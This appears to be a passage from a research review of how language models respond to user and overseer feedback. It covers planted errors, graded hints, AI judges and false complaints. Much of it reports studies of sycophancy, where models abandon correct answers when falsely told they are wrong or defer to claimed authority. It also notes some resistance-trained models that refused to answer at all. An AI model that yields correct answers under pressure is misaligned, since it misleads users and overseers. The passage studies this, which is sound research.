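Both could be true, as an invented example shows. Suppose that on 100 problems a weaker model makes 40 slips and 10 misunderstandings, while a stronger one makes 2 slips and 10 misunderstandings. Suppose also that both models repair every slip after a bare complaint but need a diagnosis to repair a misunderstanding. The bare complaint then leads the weaker model to repair 80% of its errors and the stronger model 17%. The diagnosis adds ten right answers for each model, which is 20% of the weaker model's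 errors and 83% of the stronger model's.

Whether stronger models need less detailed feedback depends partly on how we measure the benefit of feedback. If a model succeeds in a share p of cases without feedback and a share q with it, feedback raises the success rate by q − p and removes (q − p) / (1 − p) of the failures. A strong model has few failures without feedback, so its gain in percentage points will be small even if feedback removes nearly all of them.

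### Planted errors and three levels of feedback

Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave two models the same errors and the same levels of feedback. They started with 500 difficult requests about software, mathematics and logic, along with answers by OpenAI's o3. Gemini 3 Flash planted errors in these answers by swapping cause and effect, leaving out a crucial detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing a piece of logic. In one example, it removed the condition from a database command for deleting inactive users, so the command would delete all users. For each error, Gemini 3 Flash also wrote three short, casual replies, one saying only that the answer was wrong, one naming the problem, and one giving the fix.

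Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, then revised the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro saw the fix for each error and judged whether the error was gone. The table shows the percentage of errors repaired.

| Model | No feedback | "Wrong" | Problem named | Fix given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3 | 89.7 | 92.8 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 59.5 | 65.9 | 80.8 |

(The text of the paper has 42.7% and 77.9% for Qwen3-8B's first and last figures.)

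Detailed feedback helped Gemini, the stronger model, at least as much as Qwen when measured by the share of failures it removed. Of the failures that remained without feedback, the bare complaint removed 25% for Gemini and 20% for Qwen, naming the problem removed 47% and 33%, and giving the fix removed 68% and 62%. In percentage points, the fix helped Gemini much less (9.3, compared with 31.6 for Qwen) because Gemini had fewer failures to begin with.

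The middle columns are less certain than the outer ones because they cover only 100 requests per type of error. Gemini 3 Flash also planted the errors it later repaired, which may have made them easier for it to find. Models that repair a similar share of errors without feedback can still gain different amounts from it. In a smaller trial, GPT-OSS-20B repaired 48.5% of errors without feedback, almost the same as Qwen3-8B, but only 54.7% with feedback.

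A bare complaint can also do harm. According to an appendix, it lowered Gemini's success on swapped causes and effects from 84.8% to 79.6%, although it helped with the other three types of error. This drop of about five percentage points may be chance. If it is real, one possible reason is that a sentence with cause and effect swapped still contains all the right terms, so a model told only that something is wrong may change something else. Naming the problem raised success on these errors to 91.1%.

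### Real complaints and the AI judge

Feedback also helped both models with real users' complaints, removing 63% of Gemini's failures and 36% of Qwen's, but the scoring was much less reliable. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human ones using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa was 0.81 for planted errors and only 0.24 for real complaints. The judge could check only whether a revision did what the user asked, and a user who writes "that's wrong" hasn't specified what to change.

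AI judges did even worse when they had to choose between two revisions without seeing the feedback. In 205 cases, Gemini 3 Flash repaired the planted error with feedback but not without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as judge, preferred the repaired answer in only 54.6% of them. Qwen3-8B had 574 such cases, and the same judge preferred the repaired answer in 80.9%. With real complaints, the figures were 34% for Gemini 3 Flash's revisions and 54% for Qwen3-8B's.

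The judge could spot most planted errors in an easier test, choosing the original answer over its corrupted copy at least 96.6% of the time. But two revisions differ in many ways besides the planted errors, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the judge gave too much weight to style.

They also had Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen3-8B's revisions. Gemini picked the repaired answer in 87.7% of cases where it could repair the error without feedback, but in 72.2% of cases where it had needed feedback. So errors that a model can't repair alone also seem to be harder for it to recognise when judging. Studies that score revisions by an AI judge's preference may therefore underestimate the benefit of feedback, especially for strong models, because few judges are much stronger than they are.

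### Hints that deepen after failure

Le and colleagues measured how much detail each model needs. Their benchmark, PAIR-Bench, has 440 faulty Python programs that people submitted to Codeforces, a programming contest site. The overseer, GPT-OSS 120B, receives a correct version of each program and writes hints at six levels of detail. The table shows an example of each level for a program that miscounts repeated values.

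| Level | What the hint reveals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Symptom | The output is too large. |
| 2 | Kind of input | The program fails when the input contains duplicates. |
| 3 | Missing information | It doesn't keep track of repeated values. |
| 4 | Location | The fault is probably in the loop that updates the count. |
| 5 | Missing idea | A value seen once needs different treatment from one seen several times. |
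| 6 | Direction of the repair | Add repeated values up instead of overwriting them. |

A model first tries to repair the program without a hint. If some tests still fail, the overseer picks a group of related failures and gives a level 1 hint about it. Each time the group still fails, the next hint is one level deeper. Once the model repairs the group, hints on the next group start one level shallower than the hint that worked, so a model that needs a level 3 hint for its first group starts the second at level 2. The model gets at most three hints per group and ten in all.

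A group scores 6 points for hint efficiency if the model repairs it at level 1, 5 at level 2, and so on down to 1 at level 6. It scores 0 if the model never repairs it. The other columns give the percentage of programs that passed every test.

| Model | Before hints | After hints | Same number of turns, no hints | Hint efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.7 | 99.3 | – | 4.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 53.2 | 95.5 | 78.6 | 3.76 |
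| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 35.9 | 90.9 | 57.7 | 3.61 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.2 | 72.0 | – | 2.76 |

DeepSeek, the stronger model, gained 33.6 points and Gemma gained 61.8, but DeepSeek repaired 98% of the programs it had failed at first and Gemma repaired 69%. DeepSeek also needed less detailed hints, since the hints become more detailed only after a failure.

Some of this improvement came from extra tries. Qwen3 Coder gained 55 points with hints, which was 33 more than it gained from the same number of revisions without them. Gemini gained 42 points with hints, 17 more than without. Both models had just under 79% fewer failures with hints than after the unaided revisions. This is some evidence that hints don't become less useful as models improve, but two models are too few to show a trend. In the runs without hints, the models also kept revising a failed program instead of starting again, which Verma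 found can hold small models back.

The weaker models' results depended more on which model wrote the hints. When DeepSeek V3.2 replaced GPT-OSS 120B as the overseer, the final success rate fell by 3.4 points for Gemini, 10.9 for Llama 3.3 70B and 12.3 for Mistral Small. Weaker models also gained more when the overseer could give any amount of detail from the start. Gemma's success rate rose from 72.2% to 80.2% and Gemini's from 95.3% to 97.5%.

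### Why a hint mostly repairs the failure it describes

A program can be wrong in several unrelated ways. It might miscount duplicates and also run too slowly on long inputs, and a hint about duplicates contains nothing about speed. PAIR-Bench separates such errors more sharply than ordinary conversation would. Its software groups failed tests by the lines that the correct program runs, the form of the expected output, and the type of failure, such as a time-out or a wrong value. The overseer writes each hint from a few tests in one group, and the software rejects hints that reveal more than their level allows. A model that is given only a symptom may also add a special case for it without fixing the underlying rule.

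After a hint describing one group of tests, the models fixed on average 43% to 72% of the tests in that group. The tests they fixed outside the group made up 7% to 11% of all tests. Le and colleagues conclude that most repairs are local. The comparison exaggerates how local they are, because the first percentage is a share of the group and the second is a share of the whole test set. If 20% of all tests were failing outside the group, fixing 10% of all tests there would mean fixing half of those failures.

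In PAIR-Bench, the stronger models were not clearly better at applying a hint to other failures. DeepSeek came third on that measure, although it also had fewer failures left to fix. Lee and colleagues' experiment, which disclosed only half of each checklist, is firmer evidence that repairs are limited to the errors that the feedback points out.

### What a strong model can work out for itself

How much detail a strong model needs seems to depend on whether the task contains the missing information. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared five fresh attempts at a task with five attempts that each followed feedback on the previous failure. On short programming tasks, the only feedback was that the program had failed hidden tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 17 to 26 points higher with this feedback than with fresh attempts, while the scores of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash differed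 by no more than 3.3 points.

Sonnet could apparently work out from the task why its program had failed. Qwen3 Coder Flash sent back exactly the same program in 48% of its revisions on coding tasks, while Sonnet never did. These results limit the case for fresh attempts, since much of the evidence for it came from small models.

On tasks that required specialist knowledge, a complaint without details didn't help even strong models. Each answer had to meet a list of requirements that the models couldn't see. The table combines the results of five models and shows how many of the requirements that the first answer failed were met by the best later attempt.

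| Condition | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Fresh attempts | 36.5% |
| Bare complaint | 34.4% |
| Criticism from a model that hadn't seen the requirements | 36.8% |
| Criticism from a model that had seen them | 73.8% |

The two kinds of criticism differed in what the overseer knew, and only criticism from an informed overseer helped. Some of that gain probably came from the model learning what the graders wanted, as it did with the checklists in RefineBench.

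Detailed feedback can either narrow or widen the gap between models. Yen and colleagues tested how well models follow complex instructions, and the gap between the best and worst model was 33.3 points with fresh attempts but 6.7 when models received a verdict on each requirement. On one of the programming benchmarks, details of the failed tests widened the gap from 10.8 points to 51.7. A model has to work out what to change from a failed test, whereas a verdict on a requirement nearly states it. The stronger model also gained more on research code, where going from the error log to advice in words gained GPT-5 34 points and GPT-5-nano 14.

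Stronger models do seem to benefit less from being told where a bug is. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Shi, Yang and Chen (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna accurate information about bugs in SWE-bench Verified and let it search each project freely. It solved 73.4% of problems without help, 74.2% with the names of the faulty files, and 76.2% with the exact functions or classes. It solved 77.8% with a description of the cause, and 80.0% with both the cause and the exact location. File names alone therefore added 0.8 points, compared with 7.7 points for the open models that Al Awad and Ivanov tested. The two studies used different set-ups, but a stronger agent probably finds the right file without help.

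Shi and colleagues then removed the clues to location from the bug reports. File names now raised success by 4.0 points, and the cause and location together raised it by 13.0. This supports the idea that detail helps when the model can't get it elsewhere, but it doesn't help on every hard problem. On 221 bugs from SWE-bench Pro, which usually need changes in several files, the cause and location together raised success only from 50.2% to 52.9%, slightly less than location alone did. Shi and colleagues ran each problem once per condition, so differences of two or three points may be chance. GPT-5.6 Luna also wrote the descriptions of the causes, and it could see the original fix when it did.

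Detailed feedback may even hinder strong models. *When Benchmarks Talk* (Pan, Shar and colleagues, 2025) tested ten older models on programming tasks with key facts removed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the full task and solution, gave the feedback. Paragraphs of explanation and comments on particular lines of code helped most, probably because they contained more of the missing facts. But for stronger models such as GPT-4o, comments on lines of code made the program worse more often when Claude had been right about whether the program was correct than when it had been wrong. The study checked only this overall verdict, so the code Claude suggested could still have been bad.

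Liu and colleagues found that criticism sometimes helped weaker translation models but often led stronger ones to revise too much. For several models, the revised translations were worse than the first drafts even with whichever critic turned out best.

### Whether the remaining errors are harder to repair

Li argues most directly that the errors strong models still make are harder to repair. In his test on grade-school mathematics, DeepSeek got 94% of problems right. But when he asked the models to check their work, DeepSeek repaired a smaller share of its errors than GPT-3.5 or Claude 3 Haiku did. Li calls this a paradox and suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. By the models' own classification, 77% of DeepSeek's errors were in logic or in setting up the problem, while 62% of GPT-3.5's were in calculation.

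The difference in those repair rates could easily be due to chance, because DeepSeek had only 30 errors to repair. The gap was much larger when the models had up to three rounds to check and solve the problem again. DeepSeek repaired 6 of its 30 errors, GPT-3.5 repaired 114 of 168, and Claude 3 Haiku repaired 90 of 148.

A model that solves nearly everything fails only on the problems that are hardest for it, and perhaps a few with faulty answer keys, so it need not be paradoxical that its errors are harder to correct. Li's experiment also gave the models no information from an overseer. It shows that DeepSeek had trouble correcting its errors on a second look, but not whether a diagnosis would have helped.

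Tests with planted errors can't settle whether stronger models need less detailed feedback, because planted errors are easier to find than errors that models make themselves. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had twelve models review code for computer chips. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real errors, most of which came from code that other models had written, but only 9 of 504 planted ones. Mahmud suggests that planted errors are easier to spot because each changes one visible symbol, while a model's error is in code that the model wrote to look right.

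A model's own errors may be even harder for it to correct. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models corrected errors in text presented as someone else's but left the same kind uncorrected in their own. On one set of mathematics problems, models used 179.5% more words that signal a correction, such as "but" and "however", when the errors were presented as someone else's. For some of the errors, the result was guaranteed because the experimenters had chosen ones that the models had already failed to correct.

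Gemini 3 Flash's 86.3% without feedback therefore probably overstates how well it would repair its own mistakes. A bare complaint added 3.4 points, but it could add more or less when the mistake is the model's own, depending on whether the model can find the error once it is told there is one.

On balance, stronger models need less help with what they can work out from the task, such as which file is faulty or why a short program failed. They gain at least as much as weaker models from being given facts they lack, and they often use those facts better. The evidence doesn't show how a model's need for feedback on its own errors changes as it improves. None of these studies tested this directly by giving a weak and a strong model the same levels of feedback on their own answers to problems both got wrong, then comparing the results with fresh attempts.

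## What happens when a correct answer is called wrong

When an overseer wrongly rejects the answer of 40 km/h in the car problem, the model can obey and change its answer however sure it was, or it can treat the complaint as evidence and weigh it against its confidence. Suppose the overseer complains about 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. An answer with a 95% chance of being right before the complaint still has a 70% chance afterwards (0.095 / (0.095 + 0.04)), so the model should keep it. An answer that started at 60% falls to 16%, so the model should look for another.

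Researchers call it sycophancy when a model gives in to a user's unsupported view. Laban and colleagues measured this in 2023 with the FlipFlop experiment, in which a user challenges a model's answer without giving a reason. All ten models they tested became less accurate, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026). The original paper, *Are You Sure?* (2023), reports that the most damaging wording of the challenge lowered accuracy almost three times as much as the least damaging. The models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, which suggests they are somewhat sensitive to their own uncertainty. Accuracy can still fall, because a model that abandons a wrong answer may choose another wrong one.

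Mrinank Sharma and colleagues also published a test in 2023 that, according to *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), measures whether a model reverses a correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?" They traced sycophancy partly to training on human preferences. Neither study shows whether complaints do more harm than good today. *PARROT* (2025) reports that in SycEval, a 2025 study, changes from wrong to right outnumbered changes from right to wrong.

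### A chemistry model under false complaints

In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (October 2026), Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Resonance-8B, to predict the main product of a chemical reaction. In stage 1, the model imitated reasoning written by a larger model, Kimi K3. In stage 2, it trained on its own correct answers, and in stage 3, it learned to prefer its correct answers to its wrong ones. Its accuracy was 28.7% after stage 1, 38.9% after stage 2 and 41.6% after stage 3.

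After the model gave its first answer for each of 5,000 reactions, the experimenters sent it a scripted message, regardless of whether the answer was right. One message told the model that its answer was incorrect. Another, the neutral control, asked it to review its work and either keep or change its answer. The control measures how many answers models change just because they are asked to look again. The table gives the breakage rate, then the repair rate, in percent.

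| What the model received | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Review your work" (neutral) | 5.7 / 1.3 | 3.2 / 1.1 | 3.6 / 1.8 |
| "There may be an issue" | 10.6 / 2.8 | 7.8 / 2.9 | 11.7 / 3.9 |
| "Incorrect" | 31.0 / 6.3 | 21.5 / 6.0 | 32.3 / 6.4 |
| "An evaluator marked it incorrect" | 26.6 / 5.2 | 19.9 / 5.6 | 30.1 / 5.8 |
| "Correct" | 2.5 / 0.9 | 1.9 / 1.0 | 2.6 / 1.7 |
| No feedback (fresh attempt) | 41.8 / 17.2 | 28.0 / 17.7 | 25.1 / 17.4 |

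When the experimenters called its answers incorrect, the model abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers and repaired only about 6% of its wrong ones. In the neutral review, it abandoned just 3% to 6% of its right answers, so most of the losses came from being told the answers were incorrect rather than from reviewing them again.

Training made the model more accurate but not more robust. Compared with the neutral review, the complaint lowered accuracy by 3.7 points after stage 1, 4.1 after stage 2 and 9.2 after stage 3. This is partly because a more accurate model has more right answers to lose, but the loss also grew as a share of the model's accuracy, from 13% to 22%. Stage 3 seems responsible for that growth, since breakage had fallen in stage 2. Aneesh and colleagues trained each version only once, so another run might turn out differently.

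They conclude that the model treats a complaint as an instruction to change its answer. But their message was partly an instruction, because it also told the model to find where its reasoning went wrong and give the correct product. The milder message, which asked the model to double-check, turned far fewer correct answers into wrong ones. The model also had little to check the complaint against, because the chat format had removed its earlier reasoning and left only its answer. Since a reaction has many conceivable products, the model may often have replaced one wrong answer with another, so the low repair rate doesn't mean that it kept its original wrong answers.

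### How often the overseer must be right

These rates show how reliable an overseer has to be before complaining does more good than harm. Let p be the share of complaints that are justified, r the repair rate and b the breakage rate. A justified complaint adds r right answers on average, and a false one removes b. The expected gain per complaint is

p·r − (1 − p)·b

This is positive when p·r is greater than (1 − p)·b. Collecting the terms in p gives p·(r + b) > b, so the break-even point is

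p = b / (r + b)

For the chemistry model after stage 1, at least 31.0 / (6.3 + 31.0), or 83%, of an overseer's complaints must be right to avoid lowering its accuracy. The threshold is 78% after stage 2 and 83% after stage 3. An overseer whose complaints are right three times out of four would therefore make this model less accurate.

These figures compare complaining with leaving the answer alone. If the overseer would otherwise ask for a neutral review, the repair and breakage rates after that review must be subtracted. For stage 1, this leaves a repair rate of 5.0% and a breakage rate of 25.3%, and the break-even point stays at 83%. For stages 2 and 3, the subtraction raises the break-even point to 79% and 86%. The neutral control therefore confirms that the complaint itself causes the damage, but it hardly changes how reliable the overseer has to be.

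Asking for a fresh attempt requires much less accuracy from the overseer. By the same formula, the break-even points are 71%, 61% and 59%, close to the share of answers that were wrong at each stage. This is expected, because redoing every answer should leave average accuracy unchanged. An overseer who picks out wrong answers even slightly better than chance therefore improves accuracy by asking this model to start again. After stage 3, a fresh attempt repaired more wrong answers than the complaint did and broke fewer right ones.

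The formula gives equal weight to breaking a correct answer and repairing a wrong one. It also assumes that the rates don't depend on which answers the overseer complains about. But false complaints are probably more common on hard questions, where the model is more likely to abandon a correct answer, and this would raise the break-even point.

### Size and room to reason

Other small models need a similarly reliable overseer. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports breakage rates of 41.8% and 43.1% and repair rates of 12.5% and 14.0%, so complaints must be right about three quarters of the time to break even. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), the breakage rate was 3.9 times the repair rate for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.7 times for one with 14 billion, which lowers the break-even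 point from 80% to 41%. The researchers had predicted that the breakage rate would exceed the repair rate at every size. They had few wrong answers to test, so the repair rates are noisy, but the ratio fell steadily as model size increased in both model families.

Size can't be the whole explanation, because Lee got very different results with Qwen3-8B, the model that Aneesh and colleagues trained to make Resonance-8B. Lee challenged every answer and varied how much the model could write before answering again.

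| Model | Reply limit (tokens) | Repair rate | Breakage rate | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96 | 12.3% | 8.4% | 41% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 | 43.2% | 13.6% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 37% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 43.1% | 12.6% | 23% |

When given room to reason, both models repaired far more wrong answers, while how often they broke right ones changed much less. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) also reports that written reasoning protects right answers more than wrong ones. Too little reasoning may partly explain what went wrong in the chemistry study, because Resonance-8B had learned to reason briefly and rarely recheck a step. Lee's multiple-choice format may also have made repairs easier.

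Since Lee's overseer complained about every answer, the share of justified complaints equaled the share of wrong answers. OLMo-2 7B got 76.6% of one set of science questions right, so 23.4% of the complaints were justified, slightly below the model's break-even point of 26%. Its accuracy fell by 1.2 points, although a drop that small could be due to chance.

Uncertainty only partly explains why models abandon right answers when told they are wrong. Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%. An overseer also can't tell from a model's apology whether it has changed its answer. In full replies on general-knowledge questions, OLMo-2 began by conceding the point 80% of the time but abandoned only 19.7% of its right answers.

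### Doubt, authority and false arguments

A false complaint can express doubt, cite an authority, or name a specific wrong answer. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, compared all three on the same questions and found that the most damaging kind depends on the model. Qwen3-4B reacted about equally to doubt and claimed authority, but naming a wrong answer made it give up 15.4 percentage points more of its right answers than doubt did. For Gemma 3 4B, claimed authority did the most damage, 36.5 points more than doubt. SmolLM3-3B adopted every specific answer the overseer suggested, right or wrong. These three models could write only four tokens, too few to check an answer.

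Nee and colleagues also reanalysed records from older commercial models. GPT-4o-mini was very robust to one kind of complaint, giving up only 3.9% of its right answers when the overseer named a wrong one. But it answered 79.1% of questions correctly at first, and only 29.8% stayed correct under all three kinds of complaint, so doubt or authority must have made it give up more than half of its right answers.

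Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found the same inconsistency across eleven frontier models in about 760,000 tests, each paired with a control that left out the challenge. How the models ranked when a challenge only questioned their answer was almost unrelated to how they ranked when it asserted the opposite. A single sycophancy score can't distinguish the models that responded to a challenge by working the problem through again from those that dropped right answers without any written work.

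Tone can also matter. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tested eleven wordings, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." The more aggressive wordings led to more agreement. Kim and Khashabi found in 2025 that casual feedback swayed models more than formal criticism, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They also found that detailed reasoning made models more likely to give in even when its conclusion was wrong.

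*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models on probability exercises and suggested a wrong answer to them in three ways. Average performance fell most, by 34%, when the wrong answer came with a mistaken solution that one of the models had written earlier. The other two ways reduced it by 11% and 7%. Strong models were not much safer, and DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, which did well without the suggestion, were among the most vulnerable. The mistaken solutions were probably more plausible than most people's errors, because each came from the best-performing model among those that had failed that exercise.

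### Signs that models weigh complaints

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) ran the clearest test of whether models respond to evidence or obey. They took questions that GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had answered correctly, and added a claim that a particular wrong option was right. They kept the claim the same and varied who made it.

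The source's credibility affected how often the models accepted a false claim, which suggests they were not only obeying the user. They followed the claim much more often when it came from an expert or a textbook than when the user offered it as a personal belief, and more often as the source's stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

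Shapira and colleagues also tested whether models give in to please the user. They told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The false claim had about the same effect in both cases, and separate checks showed that the models had understood the difference.

These results suggest that current models treat a claim as evidence but often give it too much weight. The source of the claim also matters, since an unsupported claim swayed models more when it came from the user than when it came from an unnamed third party. The prompts told the models to reply with only a letter, which may have prevented them from checking the claim against the question. Giving in to a false claim can also be reasonable. A model with good reason to think that a source is right 90% of the time should sometimes defer to it, even though it will occasionally give up a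 right answer.

### Models that hold their ground

Some current models rarely give in when they can check the answer. In *TrussTutor-Bench*, Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models as tutors on 200 engineering problems about the forces in a truss, a frame of connected bars. The model saw a student's correct solution. The student insisted that the solution was wrong, citing friends, professors and the answer key, and asked where the mistake was.

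Models sometimes rejected correct work on problems they had solved themselves. Gemini 4 Argon did so 1.6% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.5%, and GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model, 50.0%. A model's skill at solving the problems only loosely predicted how often it confirmed correct solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of the problems but confirmed only 78.0% of the correct solutions, while Claude Fable 5.1 solved 86.0% and confirmed 92.5%.

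The models were judging a student's work, so the test doesn't show how firmly they defend their own answers. Apostolakis and colleagues also didn't ask a neutral question about correct work, so some of the rejections may reflect a general tendency to find fault. The chemistry study could rule this out because it had a neutral control.

A model's ability to verify its answer seems to protect it more than having given the right answer. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) compares puzzles that models usually solved with puzzles they usually failed. With reasoning turned off, models that had stated the right answer later conceded in 3.0% of conversations about puzzles they usually solved and 38.6% of conversations about puzzles they usually failed. With reasoning at its maximum, they never conceded on these puzzles.

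A model that weighs evidence should behave roughly this way. If it reached the right answer by luck, it has little reason to keep that answer when someone objects.

### Resisting false complaints and accepting true ones

A model could avoid abandoning right answers by never changing any answer, but then it would repair no errors. Measures against sycophancy often move models toward this behavior. In the fact-checking tests in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, training Llama 3.1 8B to withstand pressure lowered the share of right answers it abandoned by 32.9 points, but also lowered the share of wrong answers it corrected when given real evidence by about 50 points. On arithmetic problems, training it only to accept evidence raised corrections by 15.0 points but also raised yielding to pressure by 11.7.

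Shapira and colleagues found the same trade-off between models. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When a credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of these suggestions were true and corrected a wrong answer, so Opus's resistance, which looks like a large advantage in the first comparison, also left some wrong answers unrepaired.

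Giving in to false corrections and accepting true ones seem to depend on some of the same weights in a model. Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported sycophancy in two open models. When they set these weights to zero, the models gave in to users less but also accepted fewer true corrections from reliable sources. The models' performance on unrelated tasks barely changed.

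Lee's results suggest that the trade-off between repairing wrong answers and keeping right ones is partly due to short replies. When Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity to stop it abandoning right answers, its repair rate fell from 13.8% to 1.5%, but the model had to answer without reasoning. In the models that Lee tested, an internal signal distinguished the wrong answers a model corrected from those it did not. When replies were short, this signal also helped predict which right answers the model would abandon. With full replies, it did not improve predictions based on the model's own confidence.

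Training a model both to resist wrong corrections and to accept right ones can improve both skills. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two small models debate trivia questions and explored several possible replies at each turn. Each reply earned a point if its answer was right, plus the points of the replies that followed from it. They trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. In half the examples the model should hold firm, and in the other half it should give way. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B.

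| Training | Right after a false challenge to a right answer | Right after a true correction of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Only to accept | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Only to resist | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Models trained only to resist challenges did badly even when the challenges were false, and their results varied widely between runs. In a related test, some models trained this way refused to answer questions at all.

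Stengel-Eskin and colleagues examined how a smaller model trained on both skills decided when to change its answer. It switched when it gave the proposed answer a high probability and its own answer a low one, and these two probabilities predicted about 96% of its decisions. The training also helped when the challenge included no alternative answer. After "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the untrained 70B model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%, while the trained model's stayed at about 73%. This result doesn't show whether the trained model still used the challenge to repair wrong answers or had just learned to ignore it.

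Newer attempts at joint training have had mixed results. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, joint training improved both skills on three of four datasets for Llama 3.1 8B, but on only one for Qwen3-8B, which already withstood pressure well and so had less to gain.

Do and colleagues trained models playing students to change their answers only after feedback that addressed their actual misconception. After training, Qwen3-4B changed its answer much less often in response to generic complaints or irrelevant explanations, while the rate for relevant explanations stayed about the same. But the simulated students' answers were all wrong, so even the generic complaints were true, and the training taught the model to respond to relevant detail rather than to distinguish true complaints from false ones.

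## What happens when feedback on a real error names the wrong place, cause or fix

An overseer can correctly say that an answer is wrong but misdescribe the error, like the one who told the model to weight the car's speeds by distance. If the wrong detail does more harm than the complaint does good, an overseer who is unsure what the error is should say only "That's wrong."

Detail narrows the model's search for a repair, which helps when the detail is true and can shut out the right repair when it is false. Suppose a model working alone looks in the right place with probability s, follows the overseer's location with probability c whether or not it is true, and repairs the error with probability f once it is looking in the right place. Its repair rate is then:

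- s·f with no location
- (c + (1 − c)·s)·f with a true location
- (1 − c)·s·f with a false location

A true location adds c·(1 − s)·f, and a false one removes c·s·f. If a share p of the overseer's locations are true, they help on average when p·(1 − s) > (1 − p)·s, which simplifies to p > s. The overseer therefore has to pick the right place more often than the model would alone. If the model already finds the right place 80% of the time, a false location removes four times as much as a true one adds. The same reasoning applies to causes and fixes, but it leaves out the chance that a model will check the advice, for example by running tests, and drop it.

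### Wrong lines in security repairs

*PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested how false locations affect repairs of 230 publicly known security flaws in Go, JavaScript and Python software. The models always received the faulty function, a description of the flaw and an example of an earlier flaw of the same type. A repair counted only if it blocked the attack and the function still worked normally.

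The experimenters took the precise lines from the official fix. For an approximate location, they picked a random line within five lines of the true one. For an imprecise location, they picked a random line in the same function but more than five lines away. The table shows how many flaws each model repaired in a single attempt.

| Model | Precise line | Approximate line | Imprecise line | No line |
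|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 50 | 41 | 36 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62 | 51 | 49 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51 | 49 | 43 | 44 |
| Average | 54.3 | 47.0 | 42.7 | 46.3 |

Giving the precise line increased repairs by 8.0 on average, and giving the imprecise line reduced them by 3.7. On these figures, the gains and losses would cancel out if an overseer named the right line about 32% of the time (3.7 / 11.7). Giving an approximate line helped little, except with DeepSeek-R1.

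The models made only 8% fewer repairs with an imprecise line than with no line, so they probably ignored most of the imprecise lines. GPT-4.1 accounts for most of the loss, and differences of one or three repairs in a single attempt could easily be due to chance. A randomly chosen line may also be easier to dismiss than a person's plausible mistake, especially for a model that can check it against a description of the flaw. Removing the background information on the flaw reduced each model's repairs by 14 to 23, far more than a wrong line did.

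### When the faulty code is missing

A wrong location does much more damage if it also determines which code the model is given. Campos, Shariffdeen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models*, gave six models 100 bugs from Java projects. In one condition, the model was given the faulty function and told it contained a bug. In the other, it was given the three functions that an automatic tool ranked as most suspicious and had to choose which to fix.

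The single-attempt success rate fell from 19.0% to 2.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 15.0% to 3.6% for o3-mini. The average across the six models fell from 14.7% to 2.3%. But the tool's three candidates included the faulty function for only 28 of the 100 bugs. For the other 72, the models never saw the code they needed to change, so their failures provide little evidence about whether false advice misled them.

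The remaining 28 bugs are a better test of whether wrong candidates do harm, because the models were also given the right function. If the models had repaired these bugs as often as they repaired all 100 when given the true function, their average across all 100 would have been about 4.1% instead of 2.3%. Campos and colleagues report that success on these 28 bugs fell by 5.5 points, so adding two wrong candidates did some harm. But most of the overall drop came from the bugs where the right function was missing.

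Agents that can search a project themselves depend less on the locations they receive. Shi and colleagues tested six recent bug-locating methods with three models and found that none consistently raised the number of repairs, and that more accurate methods did not consistently help more. Accurate locations cut the tokens used on a repair by up to 39.2%, but the methods often used more tokens to find a location than they saved.

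### Confident wrong diagnoses

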